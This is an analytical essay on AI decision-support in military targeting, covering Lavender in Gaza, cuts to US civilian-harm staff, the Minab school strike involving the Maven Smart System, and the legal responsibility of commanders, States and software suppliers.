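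RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. Nobody has published which strikes began with a Lavender rating, how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how often the system was wrong in use. The officers are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications. They disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, while another said the permissive casualty policy continued for most of his service. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is a reason to doubt their output but does not show what reviewers did with it.

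### Limits and quotas in Gaza

The evidence on casualty thresholds is stronger than the evidence on Lavender, because the Times saw military orders and checked them with officers. In earlier conflicts, Israeli officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths in a strike and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. These officers needed approval from senior commanders only for strikes close to sensitive sites, such as schools and clinics, or strikes expected to endanger even more people. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, citing the scale of Hamas's attack and its practice of hiding among civilians, but said it had complied with the law.

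The limits seem to have influenced decisions. B. told +972 that the limit dropped to five for a time, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because a family at home could put a strike over it. His remark supports Woods's view that a low limit protects civilians. It also supports Dorsey's view, since the officers seem to have treated a forecast below the limit as sufficient. Another officer, A., said that in practice the principle of proportionality did not exist. The limit later came down again, and from 5 November officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

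A second order, on 8 October, limited the total number of civilians whom strikes could endanger to 500 a day. This allowed 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each, or 100 at five each, so planners who wanted more strikes had a reason to choose ones that endangered fewer civilians. But Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might treat 500 as a quota to fill. The high command removed the limit on 10 October. No other reported limit applied to the campaign as a whole.

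Both sets of limits depended on a poor forecast. When officers lacked time for close surveillance, they used phone activity to estimate what share of a neighbourhood's residents had left, and assumed that the same share had left the building they meant to bomb. On 16 November an Israeli strike hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. To take a hypothetical figure, if phone data had suggested that 80 per cent of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have predicted about three people in the house, which was within even the pre-war limit of five. According to two survivors, the house held 52 people because relatives had taken refuge there, and at least 42 died.

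Internal reviews could have exposed such errors, but 11 officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed. Five officers said that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets a day, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more. One of +972's sources added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. An officer under a quota gets credit for a nomination immediately but faces no consequences for a mistake that nobody investigates. A force could reward accuracy by counting a target only after an independent team had confirmed it and giving the same credit for a well-founded rejection.

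Officers normally analyse an attack plan as a group, often with a military lawyer. But A. said the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high casualty limits. If so, the legal advice covered a whole category of strikes, and the lawyer in the group had less reason to examine each one. The IDF denies making such assessments by category.

### The American civilian-harm programme

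The United States tried to improve its reviews by hiring people to do the checking. In August 2022, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan after years of deadly mistakes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. According to the Stimson Center (2024), the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts by October 2024, despite slow recruitment and a shortage of qualified people. It had also set up a steering committee, a policy office and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

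*Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how the specialists watched who entered and left a building, to tell a headquarters from a school, and considered whether a smaller bomb would do. Adding a specialist changes a review much more than adding another signature, because the specialist brings evidence the nominating team may not have about both the target's identity and the number of people nearby.

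The programme had barely reached full strength when the next administration cut it. *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* (Finkelstein, 2025) reported in March that the plan and its centre had been marked for elimination. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who regarded the rules of engagement as "overbearing", had asked the senior commanders to choose between a 65 per cent staff cut, a small office in Washington, and abolition. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reported that nine chose the staff cut as the way to save most of the programme, and two rejected all three options. Central Command pressed to keep its 16 specialists and warned that losing them would mean "an increased risk of target misidentification". These commanders had the most to gain from faster strikes, so their objections are good evidence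 that the specialists were useful.

Hegseth made deeper cuts than most of them had accepted. Fadel and Bowman report that the number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine and that Central Command kept one specialist, although a ProPublica reporter told NPR that the command had lost all of them. *Ο Χέγκσεθ αγνόησε τις προειδοποιήσεις στρατιωτικών κλείνοντας το γραφείο εποπτείας των αμάχων*, on the Greek news site Zougla, adds that in March 2026 Hegseth announced further cuts to the lawyers who advise commanders on whether operations are legal.

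The effect of these cuts on civilians is difficult to measure. An American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, by the Pentagon's count, but the full programme had not existed long enough to provide a fair comparison. Claims that the programme would have prevented the school strike at Minab are difficult to assess for the same reason.

The Pentagon has partly turned to software instead. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A defence official quoted by The New Republic called the Maven Smart System a "better layer of protection" for civilians. But Maven shows only the protected sites that someone has recorded. Without good records of past harm, staff also cannot check whether the software's estimates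 are accurate.

By the end of August 2026, Hegseth had not signed a proposal to rebuild the staff to about 70. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended a September meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters, although the United States had co-founded the effort.

Congress has some power here, since it wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to head the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm, believes that Hegseth kept a remnant of the programme mainly so he could claim to be obeying the law. In 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote to Hegseth to protest against the cuts. A bill that required a minimum number of specialists at each combat command would do more than one that only preserved the office.

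### What current policies require

Most rules about military AI were written with autonomous weapons in mind. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this focus has drawn attention away from software that may matter more. For example, the American directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive applies to weapon systems, so it generally does not cover a headquarters program that only ranks targets.

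Broader policies do cover such software:

| Policy | Application to decision support | What it asks of users and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI principles (2020) | All military AI | Appropriate judgement and care; systems whose workings staff can trace |
| British defence rules on dependable AI (2024) | All defence AI | Training, risk assessment and named people who answer for the system |
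| NATO's AI principles (2021, kept in 2024) | All allied military AI | Lawful use, clear human responsibility and some ability to explain outputs |
| Recommendations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Decision support specifically | Software that supports human judgement, with time and means to check its output |

The ICRC comes closest to describing an actual review, but it can only make recommendations. The British rules bind the armed forces and may improve a system long before an officer uses it, for instance by forcing its developers to document where it fails. None of the three government policies specifies what an officer must verify before approving a particular target. Arguably a general policy should not try to, because a mobile launcher and a warehouse require different checks. Detailed targeting instructions are often classified, so reviewers may work under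 stricter rules than the public can see.

Several of these policies include training. An American-led political declaration of 2023, which is not legally binding, calls on states to train users well enough to reduce automation bias. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise recommend practical guidance and training to keep human judgement at a high standard. But completing a course does not make an officer better at telling a workshop from a depot on Ames's screen. Training changes the review only if the officer can use what he learned, for example by opening the source photograph or sending a target back without penalty.

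### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. It binds Britain and most other NATO members. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Whether article 36 covers decision-support software is disputed. A program that displays a map injures nobody, and if everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review spreadsheets and weather forecasts. But a system that nominates people for attack can affect who dies as much as a missile's guidance does. Klonowska argued in an earlier article that the duty to review should extend to decision-support systems that are integral to military decisions and directly affect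 offensive capability. That seems the better view, because it covers Lavender, as +972's sources describe it, but not weather forecasts. A state that rejects this reading can still carry out the same review as a matter of policy.

A review limited to the software would miss much of what went wrong in the officers' account of Gaza. Lawyers might reasonably have approved Lavender as a search tool, assuming that analysts would investigate each name. The army then reportedly dropped that investigation for junior militants and, when targets ran short, lowered the score needed for an attack, neither of which required new software. To affect such decisions, the legal approval would have to specify the lowest permitted score and the checks that must follow, and lapse when a commander changes either.

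## The Minab school strike

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. It was a school day, and the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No other American targeting error this century has killed as many children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168, as Livingstone reported, while a UN fact-finding mission later counted at least 156.

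Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that they could share only part of what they knew, and the Pentagon has not released its report, so outsiders cannot check their account against it. The physical evidence is firmer. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Commercial satellites had also photographed the school for years.

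### From naval compound to school

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once been part of the base. Amnesty International, which Livingstone cites, used satellite images to date the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's images show the walls and separate entrances finished by 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows marked out for assembly and play markings on the ground.

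American records still classified the site as an IRGC facility. According to the officials, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says a note identified the site as a school, but the article, like Bloomberg's, mentions only changes to the site. If the analyst recorded only a change such as a new wall, that was a reason to re-examine the target, whereas a remark that children now studied there would have been a reason to remove it.

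The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The New York Times, as The Decoder relays it, reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. This sounds like the whole explanation, but an image from about 2019 would have been taken after the play markings appeared. If it covered the school in reasonable detail, staff did not need a newer picture to see that something had changed. They needed to look at the one they had and ask what the building was for. (The Pentagon has not published the image, and the age may be approximate.)

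### The last days of planning

In late February the Trump administration demanded an air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The officials said this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The time pressure was system-imposed, because the United States chose the date and the school was a fixed site.

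The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. On this account, the error came from a once-correct label that people had failed to update, not from an image-recognition model mistaking a school for a naval building. Earlier press reports, which The Decoder summarises, linked about 1,000 of the first day's target suggestions to Anthropic's Claude model inside Maven. Nobody has published whether Claude played any part in recommending the school.

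In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's review said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

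No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. By Bloomberg's count, Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and the officials said the team had also been deliberately left out of planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory.

It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, which US doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but the official was giving an opinion about normal practice and did not claim to know what happened at Centcom.

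### Which changes could have caught the mistake

For each failure, the table lists a change that might have caught it and a rough judgement of how likely that change would have been to stop the strike. Nobody has tested any of these changes on the Minab file.

| Failure | Possible change | Kind of change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 remarks never reached the target file | Show all such remarks in the file and block approval until someone resolves them | Interface and policy | Moderate |
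| The old label survived several reviews | Make an analyst establish the building's present use without relying on the label | Policy | High |
| The order for a massive opening assault shortened planning | Postpone fixed targets that nobody has freshly verified | Time and policy | Fairly high |
| Maven cut list preparation to minutes | Give staff back the hours | Time | Low |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Show which checks the software has not made | Interface | Low to moderate |
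| No civilian-harm specialist saw the site | Require a review before any strike on a building | Policy | Moderate to fairly high |

A fresh identification gets the highest rating because the school was easy to recognise. An analyst could have identified it without a secret source, given an image from 2018 or later and an instruction to describe the building. This check could still have failed if a hurried analyst had copied the old label into the new form. Linking the databases would have been less certain to work. It would have shown someone the 2019 remarks, but if most target files carry several old remarks, staff may learn to clear them without much thought.

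More time alone would probably not have helped. The military had about seven years after the analyst's remarks to correct the entry, most of them without a war to plan, and repeated reviews left it unchanged. A rule postponing strikes on unverified buildings would have kept the school off the first day's list even if nobody had discovered the mistake, and Centcom could still have struck the base next door that morning.

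It is also unclear whether the hours once spent preparing target lists protected anyone. Suppose one officer spent ten hours on a list of 1,000 targets, or 36 seconds per target, mostly judging whether striking it served the operation's aims. That would rarely have been enough time to discover that a building listed as a naval facility was a school. If the whole list takes five minutes, the officer has 0.3 seconds per target, too little to consider anything. Faster preparation does harm if commanders treat the finished list as though someone had checked each identification.

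Staff who believed that Maven would flag old intelligence may have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the intelligence was current. An on-screen warning, "age of intelligence not checked", would have corrected that belief. But staff would still have needed time to act on the warning, and 1,000 identical warnings are easy to ignore.

Palantir has since built new functions into Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many errors they had missed. Whether they would have caught the Minab error depends on which data they can access. If they check only the target database, they might find a consistent record of an IRGC facility.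 If they can also search the system that holds the 2019 remarks, or compare the record with recent images, the conflict should be obvious. The Pentagon could test this by running the new functions on the file as it stood on 27 February 2026, and it could publish the result.

Some targeting experts suggest an even simpler check, in which software compares the target list with public services such as Google Maps and refers any mismatch to a person. This would take few resources, and a false alarm would require only a second look. The check would miss a school that no public map showed.

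The officials Bloomberg cited were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. It may have been more likely to do so than they thought, because these specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target and the school operated openly. Staffing was an obstacle, however. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is 50 hours each for ten specialists but more than twelve 40-hour weeks for one. Restoring the team would also not have helped if planners had continued to exclude it.

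The effect of making target vetting compulsory is harder to judge. If Centcom skipped the vetting, requiring it might have been the most direct remedy. If staff vetted the site and it passed, the requirement would have changed nothing, and the problem was how they vetted it.

A strike at night, when the school would have been empty, could also have saved most of the children even if nobody had discovered the mistake. Amnesty International names night strikes and effective advance warnings as precautions for attackers who knew about the school. Planners who didn't know would have waited for darkness only under a general rule, such as one that fixed targets near civilian buildings be struck at night unless there was a reason to hurry. Such a rule would have conflicted with the aim of hitting everything at once. A warning to everyone living or working near the base might also have emptied the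 school in time, but it would have sacrificed surprise.

### The officials, Palantir and the former officers

The officials Bloomberg cited described a "cascade of preventable failures", with no single catastrophic decision. That description fits the facts they gave, but it may exaggerate the number of separate chances to catch the error, because a reviewer who reads the same wrong entry as the previous reviewer adds little protection. The officials may also have had reason to emphasise political orders and staff cuts over their colleagues' errors, and their anonymity makes this hard to judge.

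Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The two people familiar with its contracts also said that these were not Palantir's responsibilities. The claim about fault is probably right if "fault" means a malfunction, since nobody has reported that Maven did anything but process the data it received. But software can work as designed and still lead its users to check less, and a contract that leaves data quality to the customer does not show what the customer's staff believed. Palantir could add the new functions within months, which suggests that a version of the check was technically possible earlier.

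Former officials have mostly blamed people. That view appeared in the headline of Albergotti's article on the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counter-terrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

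Both sides of the disagreement about humans and AI can accept that the label was wrong before it entered Maven and that a person should have checked it. They differ only on whether the software made that check less likely. The only direct evidence is the officials' statement that some staff relied on Maven too much. The officials didn't say how many staff did so, whether any of them handled the Minab file, or what they would have done with an older system. AI was therefore a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence for its role is much weaker than the evidence for the role of the uncorrected database entry.

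### The UN finding and the American response

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". That finding rules out a stray missile or accidental damage from the attack on the base.

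The mission's finding does not establish that anyone knew the building was a school. An attacker can aim precisely at a building and still be wrong about what it is. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) states that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which readers could easily take to mean that it set out to attack a school. The crime the mission named is launching an indiscriminate attack, not deliberately attacking civilians.

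It matters more for the commander that, in the mission's view, the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and this failure "went beyond negligence". *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, uses the word "recklessly". Amnesty International had earlier said that failing to identify the school would indicate gross negligence, while attacking without feasible precautions despite knowing that a school stood beside the base would be reckless.

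Bloomberg's account fits gross negligence better than recklessness, because it does not describe anyone in the approval process who knew about the school. But commanders could have been reckless without knowing about the school, if they knew that staff had not properly verified the first day's targets and attacked anyway. They would then have accepted a risk of hitting civilian buildings without knowing which ones. To show this, an investigator would need to know what the commanders were told about the checks. The mission used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis, official Iranian statements and the 73 interviews it had for its whole report on Iran. YAC News's list of the mission's evidence contains no American targeting records, so the mission may have inferred recklessness from how visible the school was. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page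 report is not binding, although international courts might eventually use such evidence.

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and on 14 July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by early March that American forces were probably responsible. *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (ARY News, 2026), citing the New York Times, adds that Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

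After the UN report, a White House spokeswoman said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". The official's statement denies deliberate killing but does not address the finding about verification.

Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports a different defence from the journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said that the school served children of IRGC navy personnel and was an example of human shielding. Even if she is right about the pupils, they were civilians, and teaching sailors' children does not make a school a military objective. Her claim could support criticism of Iran for putting a school there, but it would not have relieved the attackers of the duty to find out what the building was.

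In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead a full investigation, and promised to share the truth. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian news site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not been made public.

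Congress may not be able to make the Pentagon release its report quickly. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished, and the committee could receive the report without it being published. Human Rights Watch (2026) has asked for more, including publication of the findings and a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants and what part automated systems play.

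### Judging the person who approved the strike

Nobody has publicly identified who approved the strike or shown what was on that person's screen. Whether the approval meets the reasonable commander standard depends heavily on which information counts as available.

The commander may well pass the reasonable commander test if he is judged only on the file displayed to him. A building labelled as an IRGC naval facility, beside a real IRGC naval base, would not have looked suspicious in a campaign against that navy. He fails if he is judged on everything in American databases, because the analyst's 2019 remarks were among them, but he had no practical way to find those remarks in a system that his own did not search.

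The fairest reading of the standard covers what the commander could have found with the means and time he had. He probably had the means, since a force that can launch Tomahawks can look at a commercial satellite image. A reasonable commander also had a general reason to ask how old the file was, because American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s had sometimes been 10 or 20 years old. He could not personally examine 1,000 buildings, but he could ask whether his staff had verified them recently and hold back fixed targets if they had not.

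Several missing facts could therefore change the verdict:

| Missing fact | Would help the commander | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | Staff told him the site had passed | He knew that nobody had vetted it |
| Contents of the file | A current-looking record with no image | An old date, or an image showing the playground |
| Reliance on Maven | His instructions said it checked for stale data | He assumed this without asking |
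| Power to postpone | Superiors had fixed the list | He could drop a target on his own authority |
| Legal advice | A lawyer reviewed this target and raised no concern | A lawyer questioned it, or never saw it |

If most of the facts fall in the middle column, the commander would resemble Ames, who approved a bad target because his screen and schedule gave him no real chance to discover the mistake. Being unable to postpone the strike would only partly help his case, since an order to strike on time does not remove the duty to cancel an attack on an evidently civilian target. If most of the facts fall in the right-hand column, he would resemble Brandt and probably fall short of the standard.

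The case against the planning as a whole is stronger. The duty to take feasible precautions applies to planners as well as to the person who approves a strike. The school had been visible in satellite images for about eight years, the building could not move, and the United States chose when the war began. Unless the unreleased report contains a reason why this building had to be hit that morning without being checked again, the planners very probably failed to take a feasible precaution.

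According to the UN mission, the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved in the meantime. The mission describes the interval as brief, while a photograph caption in the Fox News article mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the missiles arrived almost together, nobody could have learned anything from the first in time to stop the second. With 40 minutes between them, a commander with live images of the site might have seen children in time to cancel the second strike, if it could still be stopped. The public evidence does not establish the exact interval, whether anyone was watching, or whether anyone could have called off the second missile.

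## Who is responsible when the conditions made good judgement unlikely

Even if the Pentagon named the person who approved the Minab strike, that alone would do little to establish who is responsible. Whether anyone broke the law of armed conflict depends mainly on whether they acted reasonably. An individual's criminal guilt also depends on what that person knew or intended. The State is responsible if its forces breached a legal duty, usually without proof of what anyone knew or intended.

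These questions can have different answers for the same attack. In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts that the military called this a tragic accident and found no war crime. It disciplined 16 people administratively and charged nobody, according to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016). But *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) cites the American inquiry as an example of the common view that an unintended attack on civilians resulting from a failure to take feasible precautions breaks the rules on both distinction and precautions.

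### Whom article 57 binds

How far down the ranks article 57 applies is disputed. It is also unclear whether "those who plan or decide upon an attack" include people who earlier set the pace, approved the software or wrote the review rules.

A general who orders 1,000 strikes for the first day of a war has planned attacks in the ordinary sense of the word, even if he chose none of the targets. The number he orders also determines how long staff have to verify each target. The officer who writes the review rules for that campaign is in a similar position, because the rules determine what staff will check. An official who approved the software three years earlier, for several possible uses, did not plan an attack in any ordinary sense.

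The opening paragraph of article 57 is broader. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, and it does not limit the duty to planners and decision-makers. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this is a duty in its own right. He relies on the Red Cross commentary, which defines military operations as all activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". That definition would cover setting a target rate or a review policy, even if the people who set them never saw a target list, but probably not a purchase in peacetime.

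The broader duty is harder to enforce because it is vague. An investigator can easily show that nobody opened a photograph, but would struggle to prove that a general took too little care by ordering 1,000 strikes instead of 800.

### What makes a mistaken attack a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), includes a crime of excessive attack. Dahl (2017) explains in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* that the crime is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" make the crime narrower than the proportionality rule of Additional Protocol I, which contains neither word.

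Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, emphasises that the crime, like the proportionality rule, concerns the decision rather than its result. A reckless or grossly negligent decision is unreasonable and therefore breaks the law of armed conflict, but it does not meet the ICC's knowledge requirement.

The crime of excessive attack also requires a military target. If a commander bombs a furniture workshop he mistakes for an ammunition store, the relevant crime is intentionally attacking a civilian object, and he did not intend that. Article 32 of the Statute excludes criminal responsibility when a mistake of fact negates the required mental element. It does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A careless officer who sincerely believed the label could therefore fail the reasonable commander standard and still have a defence at the ICC.

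The Statute does not make failing to take precautions a separate crime, which Corn regrets. He adds that such a failure can still be evidence at a trial for excessive attack, because it can help show that the commander knew what the attack would do.

Other courts have accepted less than knowledge. The Galić judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly but not negligently. In this sense, a reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Hathaway and Khan find support for a recklessness standard in other judgments of the same tribunal, in the Special Court for Sierra Leone and in decades of Red Cross commentary, though they concede the case law is inconsistent. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) questions how much authority tribunal judgments should have on this question, since States have the main responsibility for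 trying such cases and their relationship to the tribunals is unsettled.

National law may avoid this dispute. According to Corn, a grossly negligent attack that kills someone could amount to manslaughter under American military law, and a charge such as dereliction of duty might not require a death. A court martial could therefore convict a commander of manslaughter for approving an attack even if the approval was not a crime at the ICC.

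### When superiors and States must answer

The ICRC summarises command responsibility as a superior's criminal liability for failing to act when under a duty to do so. It can apply to commanders of every rank, down to non-commissioned officers with a few subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and who failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from a "failure to exercise control properly". *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki* (2016) examines this phrase in an ICC case.

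This form of liability depends on a subordinate's crime. If Ames made an honest mistake about the workshop and committed no crime, his superior is not liable on this basis. Conditions that make honest mistakes likely can therefore protect both the officer who worked under them and the person who created them from liability. The superior might still have committed a crime of his own, or breached his own duties under article 57.

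A State can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Pacholska explains that a State is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when a commander exceeds his authority. The mental state of the people involved is in principle irrelevant, but some obligations may include a mental element. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that it does not, citing a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a 2017 British judgment on arms exports.

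Pacholska gives the example of a base guarded by an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. The system flags them as a threat, human sentries confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska concludes that if no further precaution was feasible, nobody broke the law and the State is not responsible.

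That conclusion holds if the commander's decision is the only one that matters. But in her example, someone had programmed the system to treat ignoring warnings and avoiding roads as signs of hostile intent, and frightened villagers may well do both. If the people who planned the base's defence carelessly overlooked this, the State may have breached its duty of care even though the commander did nothing wrong. State responsibility can cover bad conditions that criminal law does not, as long as the duties in article 57 extend to the people who created those conditions.

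### Four people and one furniture workshop

Suppose each file on Ames's screen is stamped "reviewed", but an analyst checks only that no field is blank, because a general has ordered more approvals than the analyst can properly examine. A private company designed the one-line display. Ames believes the stamp means someone has examined the evidence, while Cole, who commands the night shift, knows it does not. Either could have approved the strike that killed the twelve people in the workshop.

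If Cole approved the strike, he probably broke the law. He knew nobody had verified the target, and a strike on a warehouse could wait until someone had. Quéguiner considers a bombing raid based on mere suspicion a violation of the principle of distinction. Whether Cole was reckless depends on how much danger he recognised, because knowing that a check is missing differs from knowing that the target is probably wrong. If past results had shown him that one label in three was false, prosecutors would have a strong case against him in a court applying the Galić approach. If the figure had been one in 300, negligence would be a more plausible finding. The ICC would probably acquit him in either case, since he believed the building was an ammunition store.

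Cole might say that the general would have replaced him if he had refused. That argument could reduce his punishment, but it does not make the approval lawful. An opinion piece in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, reminds officers in this position that they "can say no."

Ames's mistake was honest, and it was reasonable if his training had told him that the stamp meant an independent check. In that case he committed no crime and probably met the reasonable commander standard. But once damage reports describe sawmills and shops where there should have been depots, he can no longer rely on the stamp and has to ask what the analyst checks. If he avoids asking because he expects a bad answer, a court could infer that he accepted the risk. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet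 the standard. That information would help Ames, but if he ignored it, he would be in Cole's position.

The general's case depends on what he knew about the results. Suppose his headquarters carries out 100 strikes a day, and he has read a report that 10 per cent of them hit civilian objects. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without an error is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. He can be practically certain that his target rate will lead to attacks on civilian objects. However, the crimes in the Rome Statute concern a particular attack, and for any one strike he can say that the target was probably military. Recklessness fits his conduct better, because it requires only that he accepted a serious risk.

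Command responsibility and liability for ordering would add to the general's liability only if a subordinate such as Cole had committed a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal extended liability for ordering to a person who gives an order aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed in carrying it out. It is simpler to argue that the general breached article 57, because he planned the attacks and left staff no time to verify the targets, although most of them could have waited. That breach would also make the State responsible.

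The company is the hardest to hold legally responsible. Article 57 does not cover its designers unless they helped to plan attacks, the ICC tries only individuals, and aiding a crime under the Rome Statute requires acting for the purpose of facilitating it. If the army specified the one-line display, the choice was largely the army's. If the designers knew from tests that users missed old evidence, and the designers concealed this, they share the moral blame, but the victims may still have no legal claim. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a suit that relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the United States and companies involved in building the Aegis system. A State cannot escape responsibility by blaming a supplier, since its forces chose to use the software.

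### Diluted blame and the last person to click

Prosecutors who look for an individual to hold responsible may choose the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. This protects the technology and the institutions behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control and received much of the blame.

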